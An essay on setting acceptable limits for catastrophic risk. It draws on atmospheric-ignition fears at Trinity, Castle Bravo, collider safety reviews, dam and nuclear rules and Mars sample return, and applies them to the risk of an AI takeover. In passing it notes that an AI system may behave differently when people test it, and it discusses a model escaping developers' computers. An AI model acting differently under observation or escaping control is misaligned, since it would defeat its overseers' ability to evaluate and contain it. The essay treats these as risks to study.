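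Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader allows only a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, the catastrophe is still unlikely, so the reader gives that another one in 1,000. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001

or one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. Making the calculation more precise, or reducing the published figure to zero, would hardly change the total.

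A rate of one serious mistake in 1,000 is a generous estimate for experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. Physicists are probably more careful and have more time to check, but they are hardly thousands of times more careful.

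Three kinds of error can ruin an argument, and each has caught out capable people:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside.
- The theory may be right, but the model may leave something out.
- There may be a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

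If each of the three kinds of error has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that the argument contains a flaw is 1 − 0.999³, or about three in 1,000.

The formula also makes Compton's figure look more reasonable. Someone who thought ignition was impossible if the physicists were right, but saw a one in 1,000 chance that they were wrong and a one in 1,000 chance of ignition in that case, would put the risk at one in a million. With a one in 100 chance that they were wrong, the risk would be ten in a million, above Compton's limit. An administrator who hadn't seen the calculations could reasonably have had doubts of this size, though Bethe had done some of the work himself and could reasonably have been much more confident.

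A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance that the physicists were wrong about the energy losses, and an independent one in 1,000 chance that they were wrong about how little air a bomb could heat. The chance that they were wrong about both would be one in a million. The case against ignition was strong mainly because it rested on several arguments, including Bethe's comparison with stars. These arguments were not fully independent, though, because a few physicists from one laboratory developed most of them using the same nuclear theory.

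Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Atmospheric ignition did have a plausible mechanism, and several leading physicists took it seriously enough to investigate.

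### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of four to eight megatons, according to Ord and colleagues, but the actual explosion was 15 megatons.

About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would feed the reaction. The rest was lithium-7, which they left out of their model, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle collider. In the explosion, neutrons struck the lithium-7 and produced additional fuel. The explosion's effects trapped scientists in their bunkers and reached ships outside the predicted danger zone. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

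This was a failure of the model rather than the theory. The designers understood the basic physics and knew that lives depended on the result. They worked at the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, and they had nine more years of experience and a series of earlier tests to draw on.

The designers of Castle Bravo mispredicted its yield by a factor of two to four, which is more than the lowest safety factor in the 1946 report, 1.6. But that safety factor already included pessimistic assumptions and applied only at a temperature the bomb could not reach, so the comparison does not mean that the 1945 test came close to igniting the atmosphere. Predicting an actual yield is also much harder than finding a worst case, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to do. However, a worst-case calculation covers only the dangers that someone has thought to include, and the designers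 of Castle Bravo had not thought of lithium-7.

The physicists were right not to rely on a best guess about nitrogen, because the group that met at Berkeley had also been badly wrong about fusion. They concluded in 1942 that one method of building a hydrogen bomb was sure to work, and Bethe recalled thinking that deuterium might be very easy to ignite. It turned out to be very difficult, and the first hydrogen bomb took another ten years. In 1943, the first measurements of fusion between deuterium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, gave a rate so high that for a time Bethe didn't believe them. Chadwick and colleagues report that later measurements put the rate at about 100 times that of deuterium alone.

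### Why nobody can do the same calculation for AI

Teller raised one danger with one mechanism. A reaction could spread through the atmosphere only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it, and well-tested physics put bounds on both rates. Where the physicists lacked a number, they could use the worst value they considered plausible and still show that the reaction would die out.

No comparable theory covers an AI takeover, which could happen in many ways. Assuming the worst gives no reassurance either. In the five-step takeover calculation, the worst plausible value for each step may be close to 100%, which would make the product close to 100% too.

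One part of the ignition argument has a counterpart for AI. The physicists showed that the Trinity bomb was far too weak to heat enough air, whatever might happen at higher temperatures. A company can similarly argue that an existing model lacks the abilities it would need for a takeover, whatever its goals. This is one of the better arguments because companies can test abilities more easily than goals, but it weakens as models improve. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb 2,000 times as powerful as Trinity in 1961, the atmosphere was still safe because the argument about energy losses holds for bombs of any size. AI researchers have no equivalent argument for models that are capable enough to take over.

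Nitrogen nuclei also behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, whereas an AI system may behave differently when people test it. Arguments for an AI system's safety that look independent may therefore share a weakness.

Argument failure makes low estimates of AI risk especially hard to support. Suppose a company tried to meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year with a safety argument that, if sound, reduced the risk to zero. If there would be a 10% chance of losing control in the event that the argument was flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in ten million:

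0.1 × 0.0000001 = 0.00000001

Nobody could justify that much confidence in a single argument about a new technology. Several safeguards could help, as they do in aircraft, but only if they were actually independent of each other.

High estimates are much less sensitive to a small chance of error in the argument behind them. If a sound-looking argument puts a risk at 10%, a one in 1,000 chance that it is flawed can only move the figure to between 9.99% and about 10.1%. The reasoning behind most takeover estimates is far less reliable than that, but even heavy doubt about it can leave the risk above the stricter industrial limits, as with the experts' median forecast of 3%.

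### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In May 2025, Tegmark and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "Compton constant", the chance of losing control of an all-powerful AI, and named it after this episode. Tegmark said it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it" and they "have to calculate the percentage". He hoped that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

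Tegmark said he had done a calculation like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That probability is 300,000 times Compton's reported limit. The estimate applies to a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so it is not a forecast for existing models or for any particular period. It also depends on assumptions about how well people could oversee such a system. Other researchers could get a much lower figure from different assumptions, and there is no established theory for deciding which figure is right.

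The name "Compton constant" is also a little misleading, because Compton said how much risk he would accept but, as far as anyone knows, didn't calculate the risk of ignition himself. Tegmark's definition doesn't include a limit on acceptable risk, so companies that calculated a Compton constant of 5% would still need one to compare it with.

His proposal could still be useful because companies would have to publish the assumptions behind their figures, and critics could then look for mistaken ones, like the assumption about lithium-7. The 1946 report was valuable for a similar reason, since its readers could see which numbers the physicists had guessed, in which direction they had exaggerated and where they still had doubts.

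### The 2026 dispute over the story

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for an international effort to slow automated AI development. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, added a comment comparing an AI race between the United States and China to the Manhattan Project. Zhao wrote that the project's scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". Zhao feared that competition would lead AI developers to take similarly excessive risks.

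A reply in August disputed this history. Teller did raise the concern, but his colleagues answered it long before the test, and he helped write the report explaining why the atmosphere would not ignite. The feared reaction also involved nitrogen rather than oxygen. On this account, the scientists found a possible catastrophe, investigated it with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and went ahead only after ruling it out.

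The reply is closer to the truth than Zhao's version, since there is no good evidence that the physicists who had studied the problem expected a real chance of ignition. But its evidence for how certain they were before the test is a report from a year afterward. Teller thought the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations than the report's, and the report still ends with a request for more work. Compton seems to have believed that some risk remained, and the public knew nothing about it.

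Zhao's broader point, that rivalry makes people accept more risk, doesn't depend on this example. The example may even count against it. If Buck's account is right, Compton had decided on a level of risk at which he would give up the race with Germany. In late 2023, AI Impacts looked for similar limits on extinction risk from AI and found few attempts to set them.

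## Extending the limits to a risk borne by all of humanity

Compton apparently did not derive his limit of three in a million from any rule. Kent, in his paper discussing the story, tried to work out what existing safety rules would imply for a disaster that kills everyone, and arrived at a limit of less than one in a quadrillion a year. He was writing about particle colliders, but the same method would apply to any technology that might end humanity.

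### The collider safety reviews

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. After the press reported fears that the machine might destroy the Earth, two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, one for Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They focused mainly on the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If a collision made a stable, negatively charged strangelet, it would attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

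Both groups had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. The Brookhaven committee reasoned that if dangerous strangelets were easy to make, one would have destroyed the Moon by now. The CERN panel reasoned that such strangelets would also destroy stars, which astronomers would see as extra supernovae. The panel used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

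This is an upper bound, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. But the CERN panel presented the bound as reassuring on its own. Kent tests that claim by supposing that the risk equals the bound and asking whether anyone would still go ahead.

About six billion people were alive at the time, so a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing them all comes to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. He guesses that most people would put the acceptable number under ten. The table applies the same multiplication to the main bounds from both reviews.

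| Review | Assumptions | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | Least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| CERN | Main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Brookhaven | Intermediate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven | Most cautious | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Dam engineers multiply the probability of a failure by the number of people it would kill when they calculate annualised life loss, and nobody has explained why this method shouldn't apply to large numbers of people. The leader of the CERN panel nevertheless called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. That reaction is understandable, because one in 50 million is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack.

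The reviewers also misread their own results. The CERN panel said its bound meant the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed the phrase, refined its calculations and declined to say how much risk was acceptable. The committee now relied mainly on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not try to assess. As he understood it, the US government had already approved the experiments, partly because of the first version.

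CERN went through something similar with its own, much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how its safety argument kept changing:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions.
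- In 2003, a CERN group replied that any such black hole would quickly evaporate.
- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it, so CERN commissioned more work.
- In 2008, the resulting paper argued that some kinds of black hole would grow too slowly to matter, and that astronomers' observations of white dwarf stars ruled out the dangerous kinds.

Johnson suspects that the reviewers were looking for reasons to support a decision CERN had already made. All five members of CERN's last safety group worked in its theory division, and one of CERN's leading theorists later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Still, the 2008 argument is better than the earlier ones because it relies partly on observable stars. The collider started that year, and the only damage it has caused so far is to some of its own magnets.

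### Kent's limit

To find a limit for extinction risk, Kent started from British rules for the disposal of solid radioactive waste. These required the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to be below one in 100,000, and required operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. A typical radioactive waste accident would kill fewer than ten people. Kent therefore took the rules to mean that a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable.

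Killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable as killing five people with the same number of expected deaths. The limit for extinction is then

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

or one in a quadrillion. Kent says the actual risk should be well below even this. The CERN panel's bound averages 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is two million times too high. Hubinger's estimate for AI, at about 1% a year, is ten trillion times too high.

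This still counts only people already alive. For future generations, Kent supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for 100 years. That makes

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁷ lives

or ten million times the number alive at once. Dividing the limit by ten million gives 10⁻²² a year.

The first figure depends on how one reads the radiation rules. They protect each exposed person, so read literally, they would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, because nobody's own risk would exceed one in a million. Kent gets a much lower limit, about 10⁻¹⁵, by treating them as rules about the whole accident. That result also depends on his starting point. If he had used the ceiling of one in 100,000 and an accident that killed 300 people, his limit would have been about 5 × 10⁻¹³, some 600 times looser. The 10⁻¹⁵ figure is less precise than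 it looks because it rests on fairly rough choices, although none of these changes would make much difference to a comparison with AI.

The second figure is even less certain. AI Impacts cites an analysis that puts the number of future people between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴. Under Kent's method, the limit could be anywhere from 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ a year, so it depends too heavily on a guess about the distant future to be usable.

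The step from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² is also morally disputed. Kent notes that the British rules give people in the future the same protection as people alive now. But protecting future people from radiation isn't the same as ensuring that they exist, so someone with a person-affecting view could support equal protection and still reject the step. Kent suggests that people test their own views by comparing a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. The immediate death tolls are nearly equal, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must put a high value on later generations. Kent does, but he thinks policy should follow the majority view, and he didn't know what it was.

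### Extending a dam limit to eight billion deaths

Dam safety offers another starting point, because its limits already tighten as the death toll rises. On the sloping part of the American guidelines, the yearly probability of failure multiplied by the number of deaths may not exceed 0.001. If that line, which has a slope of −1, continued to eight billion deaths, the limit would be

0.001 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ a year

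or one in eight trillion. With a slope of −2, starting from the limit of one in 10,000 for ten deaths, it would be

0.0001 × (10 / (8 × 10⁹))² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²² a year

Nuclear safety provides a second pair of starting points. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) quotes British targets for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people. The upper level is one in 100,000 a year, and the objective is one in 10 million a year. The table extends each starting point to eight billion deaths.

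| Starting point | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dams, 10 deaths, 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Dams, 1,000 deaths, 1 in a million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| British nuclear level, 100 deaths, 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| British nuclear objective, 100 deaths, 1 in 10 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

The first three rows agree in the middle column because their starting points lie on the same line. With a slope of −2, the choice of starting point changes the limit by a factor of up to 100. Even changing the slope from −1 to −1.1, starting from ten deaths, makes the limit about eight times stricter, and no regulator could justify choosing one slope over the other. The −2 results are close to Kent's 10⁻²² only by coincidence, because he counted future lives, while the steeper line reflects a special aversion to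 large accidents.

These numbers may well be meaningless. The limit line in the American dam guidelines slopes only between ten and 1,000 deaths, a factor of 100, and eight billion deaths is 8 million times the top of that range. Officials chose the line to help them decide which dams to repair, so it need not hold at larger scales. Above 1,000 deaths, they made it flat, at one in a million a year. Applied to extinction, that flat limit would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. It is almost 16 powers of ten looser than the strictest dam figure in the table.

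However, the agencies flattened the line because of practical difficulties with old dams, not because they thought killing everyone was no worse than killing 1,000 people. That reason doesn't apply to a new technology, which nobody has to build. One in a million a year is therefore the loosest limit for extinction that anyone could reasonably take from the American charts. Nearly all the published AI estimates exceed even that limit, so the comparison doesn't depend on extending the line.

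A limit for the whole world would also have to cover every source of the risk, whereas dam guidelines apply to one dam at a time. If 100 companies or laboratories were each allowed a one-in-a-million yearly risk of causing extinction, the total would be one in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. Governments would have to divide a limit on extinction among developers, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among failure conditions, and each developer's share would shrink as the number of developers grew.

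### Why extinction may need a stricter limit

Simple scaling treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths, which ignores, among other things, that nobody would be left to tighten a limit that proved too loose. Nobody could claim compensation either, and the prospect of such claims gives dam owners a reason to be careful. A limit on extinction risk has to be right from the start, so it needs a margin for error that other limits can do without.

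Outside help would also be impossible, whereas after a flood, rescuers and money come from places that stayed dry. The dam engineers argue for a steeper line because local institutions can be lost, and this argument is much stronger when a disaster destroys every institution.

Counting future generations makes extinction look worse and the loss from waiting look smaller. If humanity could last another billion years, as Kent supposes, a ten-year delay would take up only one hundred-millionth of its future. Someone who gives every later generation full weight should therefore accept the delay for any reduction in extinction risk greater than one in 100 million. Bostrom's life-expectancy model leaves those generations out, and its best launch date can come while the risk is still 19%.

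It may also matter whether people face a danger together or separately. Suppose two hazards each give everyone alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. In the first, the risks are independent, so about 8,000 people die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. In the second, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

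Kent argues from two principles that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. The first is that losing *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad for society as losing one. The second is that rational people are averse to risk, so they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. This is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to make a profit.

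This is an argument about what people should prefer, and Kent offers no survey of what they do prefer. Insurance is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers financial losses that people would be alive to feel. Someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer either hazard. Some people might even prefer the shared one, since it would leave nobody bereaved. But most people care about things they expect to outlast them, such as their children, their work or their country. The shared hazard could destroy these things, while the first would leave nearly all of them intact. That seems a better reason than the insurance analogy to fear the shared risk more.

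### Objections to very small limits

The most obvious objection, which Kent calls "partially fair", is that he counts the harm from a risk but not the benefits of taking it. Physics research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh an extinction risk of 10⁻¹⁵. Kent replies that his figure of 120 deaths already allows for benefits, because the collider would not have gone ahead if it had been expected to kill that many people, despite everything physicists hoped to learn from it. He adds that the reviewers had claimed the risk was negligible, and benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible.

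The benefits of AI could be much larger than those of a collider, and they might reach everyone who bears the risk. If a new technology would cure most cancers but was certain to kill 120 people, many governments would probably approve it. But by Kent's reasoning, a 10% risk of extinction is at least as bad as the certain death of 800 million people. Even that risk is worth taking in the life-extension models on some assumptions, but not in the growth model that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. So large benefits are a good argument for a looser limit than 10⁻¹⁵, but they don't show how much looser it should be.

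Doing nothing also carries a risk of extinction, which a powerful technology might reduce. Kent lists asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems among the dangers humanity already faces. Extinction from any of these would prevent future generations from existing, as would extinction caused by the technology. The decision should therefore depend on whether the technology makes humanity more likely to survive overall.

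Whether AI would improve humanity's chance of survival depends mostly on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose AI carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction but removes every other extinction risk forever. If those other risks total 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival would be higher with AI than without it only after about 105 years. If asteroids were the only other danger, at 10⁻⁸ a year, it would take more than ten million years. Anyone who defends AI on these grounds has to show that the other risks are high, that AI would remove them and that nothing safer could. They would also have to explain why humanity couldn't wait a few decades for a less dangerous version.

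A third objection is that nobody can verify that a risk is below such a small limit, because the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake will always be far larger than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent replies that with more theoretical work, and careful early experiments before the full programme, physicists could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a great deal. He also thinks a strong theoretical argument and a strong bound might be convincing together when neither would be alone, although the two are not fully independent.

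Physicists have sometimes produced bounds small enough to meet even the strictest of these limits. One fear was that colliders might destabilise empty space, and the Brookhaven committee put the chance of that below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused many such collisions without disaster. AI Impacts is sceptical of this argument because people can only observe a history in which they survived, which makes their survival weaker evidence than it looks. The calculated bound meets the limit, but it would be unwise to believe that the risk is really that small.

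AI developers are in a worse position because their experiment has no natural equivalent they could use as evidence. From a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, they could learn only that no existing evidence is good enough, which they could also learn from a looser limit. A limit of one in a million a year would already rule out any safety argument based on a few months of testing, and developers could at least work out what kind of evidence might meet it.

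Some people object that such strict limits would stop most new technology. Kent replies "maybe", but calls the objection defeatist and asks for specific examples. He would reconsider a strict policy if it turned out that no society could apply it consistently.

Genetic engineering is a good example. In the early 1970s, some biologists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create a dangerous new germ, but they had no theory that could give a probability. Paul Berg, who led the committee that examined the danger, later recalled that its members saw little or no risk but "nobody could say zero risk". A literal limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would have ended the research. Instead, the committee asked in 1974 for a temporary halt to certain experiments, and biologists complied. A conference the next year allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules and recommended forbidding the most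 dangerous experiments. Researchers relaxed many of the rules over the following decades as the experiments proved mostly safe.

The case supports the objection, because Kent's limit would have prevented a great deal of useful medicine. However, the biologists could start with harmless organisms in sealed laboratories and learn from the results. AI developers can do the same only while their mistakes are survivable. A strict limit would also forbid less than the objection implies. Most new technologies couldn't plausibly kill everyone, so a limit on extinction risk wouldn't affect them.

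Kent also considers the view that too much worry about small risks makes life worse. People climb mountains and eat badly because they value things besides living as long as possible, and perhaps humanity should do the same. He finds this arguable, but says existing policy counts lives because people agree more widely about their value than about anything else. A different basis for the limit would need similar agreement, and he sees no sign of it.

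### Comparison with natural extinction risks

Several people involved in collider policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a simpler standard, which Kent calls the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a risk of 10⁻⁸ a year. Such an impact would probably cause mass extinctions and might well kill everyone. Because some people might survive, Kent puts the extinction risk between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues cite one in a billion for large impacts. An artificial risk passes the test if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a more cautious version, very far below that.

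The test allows about a million times more risk than Kent's own limit. It is close to Russell's proposal of one in 100 million to one in a billion a year, although he compared his figures with nuclear safety rather than asteroids. Spread over ten years, the CERN panel's bound is twice the threshold of 10⁻⁹. Hubinger's estimate is ten million times the threshold.

Kent says many thoughtful people find this kind of test reasonable, but he is not persuaded. He asks why one distressing risk should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. Nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly defend itself by saying that this made little difference to the total number of deaths. Some asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since people can look for dangerous asteroids and may be able to deflect them.

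Kent's reply refutes the claim that a risk is acceptable merely because nature imposes a similar one. Bostrom argues instead that AI could prevent many natural deaths, and the reply doesn't refute that argument.

Regulators generally agree with Kent. The European Science Foundation found that they tend to set limits on human-caused disasters well below the natural rate of comparable events, because the public is much less willing to accept human-caused disasters than natural ones. An asteroid like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 strikes somewhere on Earth about once in 300 years. No government would let a company cause explosions of that size at the same rate.

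The natural rate is more useful for judging how much difference a new risk would make. An artificial hazard with a 10⁻⁹ yearly chance of causing extinction would take a million years to reach a cumulative chance of 0.1%. People could reasonably give other dangers priority over it, as British regulators do with risks they consider broadly acceptable. A 1% yearly risk would be the greatest threat to humanity's survival by almost any estimate of the others.

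### The one-in-a-million limit for samples from Mars

Space agencies have set a numerical limit for one hazard that could affect the whole planet. Rock and dust from Mars might contain living organisms that might harm people or ecosystems on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to prevent harmful changes from material they bring back. Since the late 1990s, mission planners have worked to a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle of a given size.

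The European Science Foundation reviewed this limit in 2012 for the European Space Agency (ESA). Its experts kept the one-in-a-million probability but cut the particle size from 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres, because something like a virus could be much smaller than a bacterium. They would tolerate the release of one particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, but only if independent reviewers agreed that nothing better was possible at a reasonable cost.

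The number has a weak basis. The original requirement used it because the public and governments already widely accepted it, and because it was strict enough to make designers face the cost of safety early. Its popularity dates from a 1973 US government notice, which used it, apparently without much consultation, for a risk that was "essentially zero". Regulators have since applied it to risks as different as getting cancer over a lifetime and dying in a single year. The experts found it almost impossible to justify, but kept it partly because so many other agencies use it.

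The experts also stressed that the limit doesn't define an acceptable risk. It covers only the release of a particle. A disaster would also require the particle to contain something alive that then survived on Earth, multiplied, spread and caused harm. The experts thought this unlikely but couldn't give it a probability, since nobody knows whether there is life on Mars. The one-in-a-million limit therefore reduces the risk of disaster by a known factor, but how much risk remains is unknown.

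ESA applies the limit to the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars, so it averages 10⁻⁸ a year. If a release were certain to kill everyone, that rate would be roughly 80,000 times the dam line extended with a slope of −1. To meet that line, the chance that a release would lead to extinction would have to be below roughly one in 80,000. Biologists may well believe the chance is that low, but they can't demonstrate it.

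Some versions of the precautionary principle forbid any activity that might cause serious harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. The experts saw that this rule would cancel the mission, so they recommended using the best available technology to prevent a release. Laboratories would handle the samples as they handle the most dangerous known germs until tests showed the samples were harmless. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) also requires officials to approve the mission again before launch, before it leaves Mars and before they commit the capsule to entering Earth's atmosphere.

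Even a limit on release alone is difficult to verify. Sensors often aren't reliable enough to confirm that a surface is sterile to one part in a million, so engineers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the record of a particular type of seal or the heat of re-entry. After the samples arrive, the most likely cause of a release is a person in the laboratory letting something out, by mistake or deliberately.

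ESA still applies the limit. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, reports that reviewers recently found it adequate but called the one-in-a-million figure "a practical convention". They recommended studying whether recent pandemics have changed what the public will accept, and reconsidering the probabilities at once if anyone finds signs of life on Mars before the samples return. COSPAR may soon change its wider rules for Mars. Its planetary protection panel endorsed a proposed update on 29 September 2026, according to Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*.

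China may be the first country to bring samples back from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028 and return the samples in 2031 (Smith, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, 2026). The Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center's *China's Mars Sample Return Mission* (2026) places Tianwen-3 in COSPAR's strictest class and refers to Chinese standards, but does not state a probability. NASA ended its own sample-return mission in 2025 after the estimated cost reached $11 billion. In January 2027 it will begin a year-long study of other ways to collect Perseverance's samples.

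The Mars limit works, as far as it does, because engineers apply it to the one step whose probability they can calculate. AI companies could similarly set a limit on the chance that a dangerous model escapes from their computers, even if they can't predict what it would do next. But scientists can study a Mars rock inside a sealed laboratory, whereas a company earns money from a model by connecting it to the outside world.

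## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

The public bodies that set risk limits for aircraft, reactors and dams answer to elected politicians and publish their limits. Most ask for comments before changing a rule. An AI company mostly decides for itself how much risk its models may pose to everyone else.

### Risks people choose and risks others impose

NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX limit the crew's risk of death or permanent disability to 1 in 270, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. The Space Shuttle's figure had been 1 in 90. The new limit covers a 210-day flight, with 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry alone, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. NASA's safety panel doubted that either company would meet the 1 in 270 limit.

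Unlike the crew, people on the ground have no choice about the risk. The FAA, which licenses these launches, limits each member of the public's risk of death or serious injury to one in a million per launch. If the capsule's return adds another one in a million, a bystander's limit for the two stages together is a thousandth of the crew's.

In 1969 the risk analyst Chauncey Starr concluded from accident records that people generally accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He reasoned that if a society has lived with an activity for decades, the activity's death rate roughly shows how much risk people will accept in return for its benefits. Economists call this method revealed preference.

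Starr estimated each activity's risk of death per hour of exposure and its benefit in dollars per person per year. He plotted the results, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The factor of 1,000 is roughly the gap between the two curves. Along each curve, risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

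Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different curves. The involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Many people would call driving and flying voluntary. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with the 1.8 power. With slopes this different, curves that were a factor of 1,000 apart at one level of benefit would meet at about five times that level.

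The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility companies instead and got at most $100. They agreed that people care about being able to control or avoid a risk, but considered any estimate of how much this matters speculative. Starr had included similar warnings, which many people who cited him left out.

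Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues doubted that people approve of the risks they live with. In 1978 they asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, smoking and nuclear power. For each one, the participants said whether its risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. About half of their answers called for more safety. People therefore live with some risks they think are too high, so accident records can't show what level of risk they find acceptable.

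The same study found that voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that affected how people saw a risk. Two factors, which the researchers called dread and unknown risk, explained most of the variation. People dreaded hazards that could kill many at once and were likely to be fatal. Unknown risks were new, poorly understood or had delayed effects, and people usually hadn't chosen them.

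Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans. Involuntary risks again tended to be newer, harder to control and less familiar to the people exposed, so it is hard to tell which of these features people object to. This time only about a quarter of the answers called for more safety, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer since 1978. The sample was small, and some results are odd. For example, participants were on average content with the risks of smoking and handguns but wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer.

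The participants rated nuclear power as the least voluntary and most dreaded of the 30 technologies, yet they wanted it to be only about two and a half times safer. That is far below Starr's factor of 1,000, although the two numbers measure different things. An AI takeover would be close to the extreme on most of these scales, since it would be involuntary, new, uncontrollable and catastrophic. People would probably want a stricter limit for it than for cars or skiing, but these studies can't show how much stricter.

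### Consent

Whether people tolerate a risk is a separate question from whether others may impose it on them. One simple moral rule is that nobody may expose people to a risk without their agreement. Doctors follow this rule when they ask patients to sign a consent form before surgery. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid driving, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

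The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a similar rule but makes it less strict. In his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and anyone who wants to override that right must justify doing so to the person exposed. It is not enough that total benefits exceed total risks, since the benefits may go to someone else.

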